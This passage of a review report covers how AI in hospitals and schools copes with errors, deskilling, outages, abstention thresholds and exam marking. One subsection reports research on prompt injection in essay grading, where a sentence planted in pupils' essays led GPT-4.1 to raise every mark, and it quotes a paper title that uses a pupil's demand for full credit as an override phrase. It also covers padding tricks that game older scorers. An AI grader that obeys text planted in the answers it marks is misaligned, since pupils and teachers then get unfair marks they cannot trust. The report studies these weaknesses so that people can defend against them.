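Staff also need their own skill to recognise bad advice. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, tested this in an online pilot with 50 general practitioners (GPs). Each GP diagnosed ten skin lesions from pictures and patient details, saw a fictitious AI's diagnosis, and could then change their answer. The AI was right about eight lesions and wrong about two, one harmless and one cancerous.

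When the AI was right, the GPs' correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8% for everyday cases and from 37.5% to 54% for difficult ones. When it was wrong, their correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22%, and their correct decisions about what to do next fell from 54% to 25%. Only 10% of the GPs scored above zero on an index of resistance to the wrong diagnoses.

Those five GPs were more likely to use a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin, and were more confident in dermatology. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since people who practise a task should be better at catching a machine's mistakes. But five people are too few to establish the reason. About three-quarters of the participants had less than five years' experience, and they knew no real patient would be affected. The pilot also measured reactions to a new tool, so it can't show whether relying on AI for years would make GPs easier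 to mislead.

General training in AI literacy may not be enough to stop physicians from following a model's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which physicians who had this training still followed such advice.

### Does unaided skill still matter?

As AI becomes more reliable, staff have to take over less often, so a loss of skill might do less harm. Jason Dominitz, who led a large study of AI in colonoscopy at US veterans' hospitals, made a similar point in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. He compared the AI to a car's blind-spot warning. Drivers may come to depend on the warning and have more accidents without it, but it might also prevent many accidents.

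*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites without it. This gain of 4.9 percentage points relative to the sites without AI could be lost if the devices fail or are taken away. The veterans' health system has since bought them for all its facilities, although a quarter of the doctors surveyed worried about relying on them too much, and the study did not settle whether using them erodes doctors' skills.

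Patients can be better off on average with AI even if staff lose some skill. If a hospital's adenoma detection rate rose 4.9 points whenever the AI was on and fell six points, as in Poland, whenever it was off, the hospital would still find adenomas in more patients overall as long as the AI was off for less than about 45% of examinations. If the gains and losses in the GP pilot held elsewhere, AI would increase the number of correct diagnoses as long as it was right more than about 63% of the time.

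But this argument depends on better AI failing less often. The CrowdStrike outage had nothing to do with the quality of any model, and even a perfect sepsis model would stop working if its computer crashed. More accurate AI might make such an outage worse, because staff would have had less reason to practise working without it.

Averages also matter less when care can't wait. A clinic can postpone most colonoscopies until its AI is back, but nurses have to keep checking for sepsis during an outage. Suppose years of relying on the alert reduced the share of sepsis cases caught by the hypothetical hospital's two-hourly checks from 88% to 80%. The hospital would then fall below its 85% minimum in every long outage, even if outages became rare.

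Some loss of skill may still be acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors who use AI may practise one part of a task less and focus more on others. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it.

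This seems the most sensible position, because the present evidence is too weak to show how much skill people lose or for how long. In their published reply to the letter and other comments, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. Sánchez likewise treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. The Polish study was the only one on skill retention among the nine that Sánchez appraised in detail, and the Norwegian trial was not among those nine.

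There is even less evidence about whole services. None of these studies measured how long a ward took to switch to its fallback, or how many patients staff missed during the switch. The Polish centres came closest to a drill, because they turned the AI off on set days and counted what doctors found. But those doctors were doing a scheduled examination that each had performed more than 2,000 times. Nurses who lost a sepsis alert at night would first have to realise that it had stopped, then fit extra checks around their other work.

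## Robustness and resilience of AI in education

Recent language models are harder to fool with long answers than older essay-marking software was, but pupils can still raise their marks by writing text meant to influence the model. When schools have lost AI tools or the platforms they run on, they have mostly kept teaching but have had to move some exams. In the best experiment on losing access to AI, pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on their own than pupils who had never had one.

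### Markers that rewarded length

Early essay-marking software measured features such as the variety of words used. Its developers fitted a formula that only had to predict the marks people had given. Good essays tend to be longer than poor ones, so the formula could predict marks well by rewarding length, much as an X-ray model can do well by recognising the metal letter in a hospital's X-rays.

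*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reviews researchers' attempts to exploit automated scoring systems. Repeating whole paragraphs raised the marks early systems gave, and stock phrases such as "on the other hand" had a disproportionate effect. Neural networks did not solve the problem. In one later system, duplicating an answer raised its score by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6.

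In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a program to generate grammatical but meaningless essays from a few keywords. Commercial marking software gave them high marks. The software agreed closely with human markers, but that agreement had not revealed the weakness because pupils rarely hand in nonsense.

### Padding, spelling and style

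Walsh and Ivan tested a newer kind of automated marker, which uses GPT-5-series models to find relevant features in an answer and a conventional formula to turn those features into a score from 1 to 5. It marks a test that asks students how they would handle situations such as a dispute between two leaders of a group project. Writing quality is not supposed to affect the score. The researchers altered 545 answers and scored them again.

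| Version of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Description of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 |
| 40% of characters altered at random | 2.24 |
| Reworded in very simple language | 2.89 |
| Matched with a question about the same skill | 2.38 |
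| Matched with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Repetition now lowered the score, and spelling mistakes made little difference until the answers were barely legible. Earlier research that Walsh and Ivan cite found that spelling mistakes strongly affected human markers, so the software may be less sensitive to them than people are.

Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one system. They report averages, which can hide changes in individual scores. The system also leaves some room for cheating. Only 13% of off-topic answers written for a different question about the same skill received the lowest score, so a student could memorise a good answer about teamwork and get some credit for it on another teamwork question.

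Style mattered much more in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, 2026), which used 180 constructed answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, with versions that kept the same content but had grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. Two language models marked them under instructions not to be biased by style. Every kind of alteration still shifted the essay marks significantly, with effects from 0.64 to 4.25 on Cohen's d, which divides the change in the average mark by the spread of the marks. The largest effect of reading level in Walsh and Ivan's study was 0.19.

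The two studies are hard to compare. If constructed essays are similar in quality, their marks vary little, and even a small change can produce a large d. Walsh and Ivan's developers had also trained their formula on 26,571 human-marked answers to a test that ignores style. A school that only gives a chatbot its rubric shouldn't expect marks to be as steady.

Some tests exaggerate how fragile AI grading is. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that paraphrasing barely affected a language model's marking of short answers, while typing errors reduced its accuracy and synonym swaps reduced it most. But the researchers suggest that, in the two failures they examined, the swap had changed the answer's meaning or broken its grammar. "The current fell" and "the stream fell" are different answers in a physics exam, so a model that marks them differently may be right.

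### Reading handwriting

Software that grades handwritten answers can fail at reading the handwriting as well as at marking the answer. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) compared models' decisions with human marking on each rubric item. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was 89% to over 99% accurate, depending on the course and question. Most disagreements came from misreading the handwriting rather than misapplying the rubric.

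On one question with 55 scripts and six rubric items, Gemini marked 96% of the items correctly. If its errors were independent, it would mark all six items correctly on only 78% of scripts. GPT-5.1 marked 87% of the same items correctly and wrongly withheld credit on 12%. About three-quarters of its errors came from applying the rubric, so better scanning would help it much less than Gemini.

Software can have difficulty reading even single letters. *Hybrid E-Assessment in Higher Education* (2026) describes an earlier program that read letters in an exam's answer table with 88.28% accuracy, which the researchers considered too low for an exam that counts toward a grade. If a paper had ten letters and the errors were independent, the program would read all ten correctly less than a third of the time.

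*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), which examines university students' handwritten solutions, measures the share of reading errors that lead to marking errors. A school choosing between two systems needs this figure as well as the reading accuracy, because a misread minus sign can make a pupil's correct answer look wrong, while a misread "therefore" may not affect the mark.

### Dialect and second-language writers

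Evidence on dialect is mostly indirect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested were more likely to continue a text in standard American English, even when the writer used African American English. The study did not test marking, but an automated marker built on such a model might treat a consistent feature of the dialect as a mistake.

In a demonstration in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT marked the same primary-school essay twice, once as the work of a "White" pupil and once as the work of a "Black" pupil. It gave the essay a higher score when the pupil was labelled "White". One essay can't show how often this happens, and removing the label might not prevent it. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites research showing that models can infer a writer's identity from an essay, and adds that little is known about how such biases affect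 automated feedback.

Results are mixed for writers using a second language. Jadhav found that non-native phrasing changed essay marks. In Grévisse's study, described in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the language of the answer explained only 2% to 4% of the variation in grades. The answers were in French, English and German, but only 1% were in German. Grading a fluent answer in French is also a different problem from grading one in hesitant English.

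A fair test has to start from the rubric, because an English exam may legitimately give marks for standard grammar, while a history exam usually should not. The school could ask teachers to score content and grammar separately, then check that changing the dialect alters only the grammar score.

### How far human markers agree

An AI system's mistakes need to be compared with those people make. In Estonia's national school-leaving exam, two markers score each essay independently, and a third marks it if their scores differ by more than 30%. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* that 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third marker in 2023, and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024.

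They then gave 781 trial essays by year 9 pupils to five language models, and 764 essays by year 12 pupils to two of those models. Both sets already had marks from two people, on a scale from 0 to 27.

| Model | Average error, year 9 | Bias, year 9 | Average error, year 12 | Bias, year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.95 | −1.11 | 3.35 | +1.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.94 | +1.71 | 4.97 | +4.68 |
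| GPT-4o | 2.66 | +0.46 | not tested | not tested |

A positive bias means the model graded more generously than the human graders. GPT-4.1's bias nearly tripled between the two exams, although the rubrics were very similar. Telling it to be stricter reduced the bias only from 4.68 to 4.27. Gemini went from too harsh to too generous.

A school could correct a constant bias by subtracting it, but a correction based on year 9 would have left both models' scores almost three points too high in year 12. The older pupils wrote longer essays to a higher standard, so the study can't show which difference caused the shift. As with the London mammography threshold, the correction needs checking for each new group.

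Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models always stayed within the range of human scores, but in their own results between 36% and 68% of total marks fell within it, depending on the model and exam. The range was also generous, because its lower end was the sum of the lower human scores on each of nine criteria and its upper end was the sum of the higher ones. If one marker gives 2 points on five criteria and 1 on the other four, and the second marker does the reverse, their totals are 14 and 13, but the range runs from 9 to 18.

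Scores can also change when the same model is run again. Karjus and colleagues asked the model about each criterion separately. If a model changed one criterion score in ten on a second run, about 61% of essays would have at least one changed score, although some changes would cancel out in the total. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* reports that researchers at ETH Zürich had GPT-4 mark 54 mock-exam answers in mathematics several times and used the variation to estimate its confidence. However, consistent marks can still be wrong.

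### Text aimed at the marker

A language model receives the teacher's instructions and the pupil's answer together, and it can mistake part of the answer for an instruction. This weakness is called prompt injection. Karjus and colleagues tested it by adding one sentence to 100 of the year 9 essays. GPT-4.1 raised every essay's mark by between 2 and 16 points out of 27, with an average increase of 6.43.

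In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic test in which the pupil knows neither the questions nor the rubric and has to reuse the same text throughout. They tested five models as markers, including GPT-5-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 30 questions with 100 real answers each. They found the models highly vulnerable, and even simple attacks could succeed against existing defences. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may resist attacks better, but a school would have to test that on its own system.

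Karjus and colleagues expect that a human marker would probably notice such text, but this protects a pupil's classmates only if someone reads the script. The service in Texas sends answers to people when its engine has low confidence in the score. A service like this could miss an injected instruction that made a language model confident in a wrong score. Software that only measures features of the writing has no instructions to override, but pupils may be able to raise their scores with the older trick of padding their answers.

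Pupils can also tailor their essays to a rubric without attacking the marking system. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays to the year 12 rubric and then mark them, and it gave 19 of them full marks. Among 764 pupils' essays, one human marker had given full marks seven times and the other twice. No person marked the generated essays, so part of the gap may reflect the model's bias towards its own style.

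### Tutors and unusual mistakes

An AI tutor has to work out how a pupil reached an answer as well as whether it is right. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, an invalid method that happens to give the correct answer. A tutor that checks only the answer will praise the pupil, who may then cross out the threes in 13/39 and get 1/9 instead of 1/3.

Teachers can prepare an AI tutor for the mistakes they see every year, but they may not anticipate rarer ones. A useful robustness test would therefore pair each common mistake with a rare one on the same problem and ask teachers to judge whether the tutor's next hint addresses the pupil's reasoning. The test should also include some correct but unfamiliar methods, because a tutor that treats every departure from the textbook as an error would do harm.

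### When a dropout predictor meets a new cohort

Dropout predictors estimate each pupil's risk from records such as attendance and grades. Suppose a school district has a tool that flags 70% of pupils who will drop out and 10% of those who won't. In a school where 100 of 1,000 pupils will drop out, it flags 160, of whom 70 (44%) will drop out. In a school of the same size where only 20 will drop out, it flags 112, of whom 14 (about 13%) will. The tool distinguishes the two groups equally well in both schools, but staff in the second would spend a larger share of their time on false alarms.

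A change of policy can do more damage. If the district starts to count pupils who log in from home as present, some pupils who have stopped coming to school will look like regular attenders. The system will then flag fewer pupils, and managers may think that attendance has improved. They may not discover the mistake until those pupils leave, possibly years later, so managers need to monitor the input data and ask about each change in how schools record it.

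When a tool that predicts dropout flags a pupil and a counsellor helps that pupil stay in school, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. If developers retrain the tool on those records, it may learn to treat frequent absence as harmless and stop flagging the pupils who benefit most from help. Schools can detect this problem by recording who received support, but those records don't show what would have happened without it.

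### Taking away the tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested what pupils could do after losing an AI tutor. The study, published in *PNAS* in 2025, was a field experiment in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 pupils practised in three groups. One used GPT Base, a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third used textbooks and other traditional resources. All three groups then took a test without AI.

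| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* also reports these percentages, which are relative to the group without AI. If that group had averaged 50 out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 41.5.

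Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most simply asked it for the answer. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, and pupils copied its errors. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would reduce the harm from copied errors but make copying more tempting.

The test measured how well students performed without the AI. Practice scores could not measure this, and on their own they would have made both tutors look very successful. Students have to rely on their unaided skills during an outage, and building those skills is also much of a school's purpose.

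But the experiment covers only part of resilience. It did not follow pupils for long enough to show whether the GPT Base group caught up, so it measured a drop but not a recovery time. Pupils had used these tutors only briefly, so they knew little about how it would feel to lose a tool after relying on it for years. The 17% gap probably arose because pupils learned less during practice, not because they lost mathematics they once knew. Their problem therefore differs from that of the Polish doctors, who had decades of experience before AI arrived.

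### Outages at Amazon and Canvas

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted services worldwide. UMass Lowell's *AWS Outage* (2025) listed ChatGPT among the university's affected services, and DW's *Outage at Amazon cloud service unit causes major disruption* (2025) reported that the outage also affected the language-learning app Duolingo.

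*AWS Outage Hit Schools Hard* (Langreo, 2025) reports that Amazon said it had fixed the fault by 6 a.m. Eastern Time, but that most services did not return to normal until after the school day. Pupils at a junior high school in Illinois couldn't open any of their learning apps because the shared login had failed, so their teachers used books and workbooks instead. The principal said such substitutes might be less "targeted or intensive" than the planned lesson, which means the school was teaching in a degraded mode.

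San Antonio's school district was better prepared than most. It requires teachers to keep five days of paper lesson plans, and at least one principal holds "unplugged" sessions in which classes work without technology. A technology chief in Tennessee told Langreo that his district had little time to train for such a rare event.

Students use Canvas, a platform with 30 million users, to find course materials, submit work and see grades. Treisman (2026), in *Canvas is back online, but questions — and final exam disruptions — linger*, reports that its owner, Instructure, took it offline on 7 May 2026, during final exams at many US colleges, after hackers put a message on its pages. Instructure had first detected unauthorised activity on 29 April. It restored the service for most users before midnight on 7 May, but many institutions took longer.

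| Institution | Time without Canvas | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| University of Colorado Boulder | About 29 hours | Most connected tools still unavailable on 11 May |
| University of Illinois | About 43 hours | Three days of exams and assignments postponed |
| University of Oxford | 72 hours | The university restricted access itself, as a precaution |

The times come from notices by CU Boulder (*Service Issue Reported*, 2026), the University of Illinois (*Ongoing cybersecurity event affecting Canvas*, 2026) and the University of Oxford (2026). They differ because each institution had to decide whether it trusted the restored platform. A supplier's promised recovery time therefore leaves out the time an institution takes to make this decision.

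The notices don't identify which connected tools used AI. Any tutoring or marking tool that students could reach only through Canvas would have become unavailable when Canvas did, even if the tool's own servers were working. For example, FeedbackFruits' *Instructure Canvas security incident* (2026) reports that some customers could not open the company's feedback tools because Instructure had taken down a web address they needed. FeedbackFruits restored the connection the same morning, but some institutions chose to keep it switched off.

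Universities handled exams differently during the Canvas outage. Axios' *Canvas outage delays college finals across the country* (2026) reports that Penn State cancelled Thursday night's and Friday's exams, Mississippi State moved Friday's to Saturday, and James Madison moved Friday morning's to the following Wednesday. The University of Liverpool kept the next week's exams on schedule and reminded students that they could submit assessments up to seven days late without penalty (*Update on Friday, 8 May*). Scroxton's *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* (2026) reports that the breach affected about 160 UK institutions but that disruption was generally limited.

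Rachel Tobac, a security specialist, told Treisman that many institutions had no clear plan for reaching students or sharing materials without Canvas. Replacing the platform may not be realistic. Schools in Virginia were using it again by August, and *Canvas is back in the classroom despite security concerns following hack* (Mangrum, 2026) quotes experts who doubted that local districts could build their own. Keeping copies of course materials and grades outside Canvas is cheaper and would have helped regardless of what caused the shutdown.

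### The supplier behind "Ed"

Schools can permanently lose an AI tool when its supplier collapses. Los Angeles schools launched an AI assistant called Ed on 20 March 2024, with a chatbot from a start-up named AllHere. Within three months AllHere had furloughed most of its staff, and the district, which had already paid about $3 million, switched the chatbot off. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) describes Ed as a platform that "later failed".

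The small effect of Ed's collapse on classrooms is weak evidence that the district was resilient. Ed was so new that few lessons could have depended on it, and schools still had the teachers and materials they had used in March. A collapse after five years might have been much more disruptive, particularly if the district had cut counselling or tutoring posts in the meantime.

### Withdrawal by policy

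In September 2026, New York City, the largest US school district, banned generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles, the second largest, announced a moratorium for all pupils. Both districts had blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and softened their position by the following August, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

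On 1 September, *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026) told Los Angeles residents how they could help decide the school district's policy. That same day, officials announced that software now blocked all generative AI tools on pupils' laptops and tablets. The school board and parents were surprised, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). A teacher who had planned the term around such a tool would have had about as much warning as in an outage.

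These withdrawals are only partial. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, points out that New York still allows controlled pilots in high schools, that the Los Angeles rules mainly cover the district's own devices, and that pupils can use chatbots at home. Pupils who have only a school laptop lose the tool entirely, while those with their own laptop may lose very little.

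Early coverage contains more opinions than results. LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found mixed reactions among experts and students. To learn how schools coped, the districts would need to compare pupils' unaided work before and after the change with work from similar districts that kept AI. Test scores alone would be hard to interpret, since lower scores might mean that pupils had lost a helpful AI tutor or that they had learned too little while using it.

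### Exam dates, scripts and appeals

In schools, when a failure happens matters more than how long it lasts. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 disrupted hundreds of US hospitals but came during the school holidays. The AWS outage came the day before a national practice test for college admission. Pupils at a Michigan high school could not check their accounts, and the principal prepared to postpone the test, but it went ahead smoothly the next morning.

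The invented school has ten school days before results day, and its two teachers need five of them to mark every essay by hand. If the software stops on the first day, they can wait up to five days before starting. If it stops on the seventh, they cannot finish in time without help. The teachers also need the essays themselves, so if pupils typed them into a platform that is offline and nobody kept a copy, the same outage prevents both AI marking and marking by hand.

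Unlike a missed case of sepsis, a wrong mark can be corrected months later if the school still has the script. The Massachusetts essay whose score was changed from zero to six is an example. A cancelled exam leaves no script, so Penn State had to work out final grades with its teaching staff.

Correcting a mark also depends on someone appealing. In Estonia, 51% of 69 appeals raised the score in 2023, and 60% of 96 did in 2024, even though at least two people had marked every essay. The 2024 appeals changed about 58 marks, or fewer than one in a hundred. Pupils choose which marks to challenge, so the success rate doesn't apply to unchallenged marks, but it suggests that some of those are also wrong.

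Appeals do almost nothing to correct marks that are too high, because few pupils complain about them. If GPT-4.1 had been the only marker of the Estonian year 12 exam, the average mark would have been almost five points too high. Pupils whose marks were inflated least could still have lost university places to those whose marks were inflated more. A school therefore needs to re-mark a random sample of scripts as well as those that pupils dispute.

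### The evidence compared with healthcare

Healthcare has better evidence than education on how well AI systems work when moved to a new place. Researchers tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems. The Estonian study covers two national cohorts, but it uses trial exams that some pupils did not take seriously. Most other marking studies are smaller. Marking research is better suited to paired tests, because researchers can run an essay through the software many times without risk to anyone. Double marking also shows how much human markers disagree, and hospital studies often lack a comparable measure.

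The best education study on the effects of losing access to AI is stronger than its medical counterparts. Bastani and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils, while the Polish colonoscopy study had 19 doctors and no control group. Evidence on outages is about equally weak in both sectors, because researchers and institutions recorded when systems came back but not how many patients or pupils were worse off.

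Medical researchers have tested whether staff keep their skills, while Bastani and colleagues tested whether pupils gain them. Teachers have to take over when an AI essay marker fails, and those who have stopped marking by hand may have become slower or less consistent, as Bainbridge would have predicted. A school can check this with little extra work by having two teachers mark the same 20 essays each term without AI, recording how long they take and how often they agree.

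## Designing for each property, and where they conflict

AI systems in hospitals and schools need to be both robust and resilient, but the design measures for these properties can conflict. A change that protects against one disturbance may lower everyday accuracy, hide another fault or leave staff less able to take over.

### Measures for robustness

| Measure | How it works | Cost | How it fails |
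|---|---|---|---|
| More varied training data | Developers add cases from other sites, machines and years | Collecting and labelling the cases | A new condition resembles none of them |
| Augmentation | Developers add altered copies of cases, such as essays with planted spelling mistakes | Computing time, and checking that the right answer hasn't changed | Real mistakes differ from planted ones |
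| Adversarial training | A program finds small changes that fool the model, and developers train on them | More computing, and sometimes lower everyday accuracy | An attacker uses a different kind of change |
| Input checks | Software rejects data outside expected ranges or formats | Keeping the limits up to date | Wrong values look plausible |

These measures can reduce everyday accuracy because they teach a model to rely less on information that is usually helpful. Suppose the invented sepsis alert finds 80% of cases normally and 68% after the laboratory changes its blood analyser. A version trained on rescaled lactate results finds 78% normally and 76% with the new analyser. The second version is more robust, but it finds more cases overall only if the readings are disturbed more than a fifth of the time. If the hospital gets a new analyser every few years and corrects the readings within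 days, the original alert is better. A requirement that limited only the fall in sensitivity would favour the wrong version, so the hospital also needs to specify a minimum sensitivity for normal conditions.

### Measures for resilience

| Measure | How it works | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Staff or software track inputs, outputs and results | Staff time and false alarms | A small fault looks like ordinary variation |
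| Safe stop | The system withholds its output and warns staff | Losing the correct outputs too | Nobody sees the warning |
| Rollback | Engineers restore an earlier version | Storing and testing old versions | The cause lies outside the software |
| Retraining | Developers update the model with recent cases | Labelling and retesting | The new version loses an old ability |
| Second system | Another model or a simple rule takes over | Running and testing two systems | Both share a weakness |
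| Manual working | Staff do the task without AI | Spare staff and regular practice | Too few people are available |
| Exportable data | The deployer keeps usable copies outside the supplier's system | Storage and privacy protection | The copies are old or unreadable |

The right measure depends on the cause. If a faulty update stops the alert, a rollback could restore it within minutes, but a rollback would not help with the new analyser, because every earlier version would misread the same results.

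### Setting an abstention threshold

Abstention serves both properties. The system gives each answer a confidence score, releases answers that reach a threshold and passes the rest to staff. Three quantities describe the result:

coverage = cases the system answers / all cases

error rate = wrong answers / cases the system answers

staff time = cases passed to staff × time per case

Suppose the invented essay marker, working alone, would give 24 of the school's 240 essays a wrong mark. Teachers need ten minutes for each essay it passes to them.

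| Threshold | Essays passed to teachers | Teachers' time | Wrong marks left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 hours | 24 | 10% |
| Low | 24 | 4 hours | 15 | 6.9% |
| Medium | 60 | 10 hours | 7 | 3.9% |
| High | 120 | 20 hours | 3 | 2.5% |

The first four hours of marking produce nine corrections. Raising the threshold from medium to high takes another ten hours and produces only four more.

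*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes two ways to choose a threshold. One uses a sample of marked answers to keep errors below a limit. The other maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index gives equal weight to the share of wrong marks that go unchecked and the share of right marks that teachers check needlessly, although most schools would consider the first worse. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes that some methods also give a statistical guarantee on the error rate. Such guarantees generally assume that new cases resemble the sample, so dataset shift can invalidate them.

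Confidence scores can also be unreliable. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested seven open language models on three sets of science answers in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*. With errors held to 10%, the larger models could mark on average only about 4%, 31% and 17% of the three sets without a person. Across two of the methods for estimating confidence, 86% of scores were above 0.8, though the larger models were right only 73% to 78% of the time. A threshold of 0.8 would have let most of the errors through. Stronger models may do better, but a school still has to set the threshold from the scores its own system produces.

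A school can instead send teachers a fixed share of essays, such as the 10% of each batch that the software is least confident about. This keeps the workload predictable, but the share stays at 10% even if an unfamiliar exam question makes the software unsure of most essays. With a fixed confidence threshold, 150 essays might fall below it, and two teachers would need just over three days to review them. Neither rule helps with essays that the software gets wrong but is confident about.

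### Abstention in Texas and in breast screening

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the largest of these systems. The engine scored 9.7 million answers, and people re-marked 28.2% of them, including a random 10%, answers with unusual features and answers below the 10th percentile of confidence. Whenever people re-marked an answer, their mark was final. The engine agreed poorly with people on the low-confidence answers, which suggests that the confidence score identified difficult answers.

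RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports a Dutch test on more than 40,000 past breast-screening examinations. The AI alone read the roughly 38% of examinations for which its result was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. This reduced radiologists' workload by about the same share. Cancer detection was 6.6 per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for standard reading, and recall rates were similar. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, so the time saved would vary with who attends screening.

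Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes a prospective study that selected examinations by risk instead of certainty. Radiologists skipped the two-thirds that the AI rated low-risk. Detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much. A screening service that copied this design would save more reading time but have to investigate more women.

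### When the system won't decide

Someone still has to act on the cases a system hands off. Sáez and colleagues sketch how a better system would handle the emergency call about the student who died of a blood clot. It would detect that the case is highly uncertain and request details that could settle it, such as which drugs she takes or whether she has had a recent anxiety attack. If the caller doesn't know and the system can't access her health record, it would classify the case as life-threatening.

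Nobody has tested this design. The questions take time during an emergency, and the cautious default could leave fewer ambulances for other patients. If a dispatch centre took 200 calls a day and 5% were still uncertain after the questions, it would send ten extra high-priority ambulances a day. An essay marker has no equivalent default, because a mark that is too high or too low is unfair to either the other pupils or the writer, so uncertain essays have to go to a teacher.

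*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis alert model that can abstain. It compares each patient's data with stored examples and labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate". It gave this label to about 20% of prediction windows for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. At a second hospital, it produced 78% to 85% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network.

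The researchers acknowledged that it was not obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate case. If 20% of the invented hospital's 280 patients were labeled indeterminate and nurses spent three minutes examining each of them every hour, the work would occupy almost three nurses around the clock. They suggested more specific responses, such as ordering a missing blood test. They also suggested treating a rise in the indeterminate rate as a signal that the model needs updating.

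A newer version of COMPOSER resolves many uncertain cases without a person. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert that sounds automatically when COMPOSER's risk score is high. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A separate calculator ranks the possible diagnoses, and the alert sounds only if severe sepsis is in the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

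On past records, this second check cut false alarms in a 20-bed unit from about 18 to 4 a day, while sensitivity fell only from 72.9% to 72.1%. Results were similar in live use at two emergency departments in 2024. This is good evidence that a second source of information can settle uncertain cases. But the study did not test the alert under a disturbance, and the design adds things that can fail, including the notes and the language model. A buyer should ask whether uncertain patients still trigger an alert when the language model is unavailable.

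### Adding protection after the model is built

*Resilience-aware MLOps for AI-based medical diagnostic system* (Moskalenko and Kharchenko, 2024) proposes dividing the work between two teams. Medical developers train a model for normal conditions and then freeze it. A second team attaches small networks, called adapters, and trains them on simulated attacks, faults and new tasks so that the model adapts quickly. The second team also corrects the model's confidence scores, using both familiar and unfamiliar images. In use, the system rejects its most uncertain cases, and people label difficult ones for later training.

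They tested this on a public set of skin images with ResNet-18, a small network. In the figures, every rejected image counts as an error.

| Condition | Conventional process | With the added stages |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 75.1% | 76.8% |
| Random faults in the model's stored numbers | 65.2% | 73.4% |
| Similar faults, after further training | 65.9% | 74.9% |
| Adversarial images | 68.3% | 75.3% |
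| Adversarial images, after further training | 70.8% | 77.0% |

The adapters alone barely changed accuracy without a disturbance (75.0%), so protection does not always reduce everyday performance. Most of the benefit was in robustness, despite the word "resilience" in the title. Random faults reduced accuracy by 3.4 points instead of 9.9, while the gain from further training rose only from 0.7 to 1.5 points.

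Under these faults, the protected model was right on 81.0% of the images it answered and 73.4% of all images, so it must have rejected about 9%. No one in the experiment examined the rejected images. The results come from simple images and simulated disturbances, and a different type of network adapted less well to new tasks. Moskalenko and Kharchenko also warn that defences against different disturbances may be incompatible, so a buyer needs to test them together.

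### Retraining can undo earlier tests

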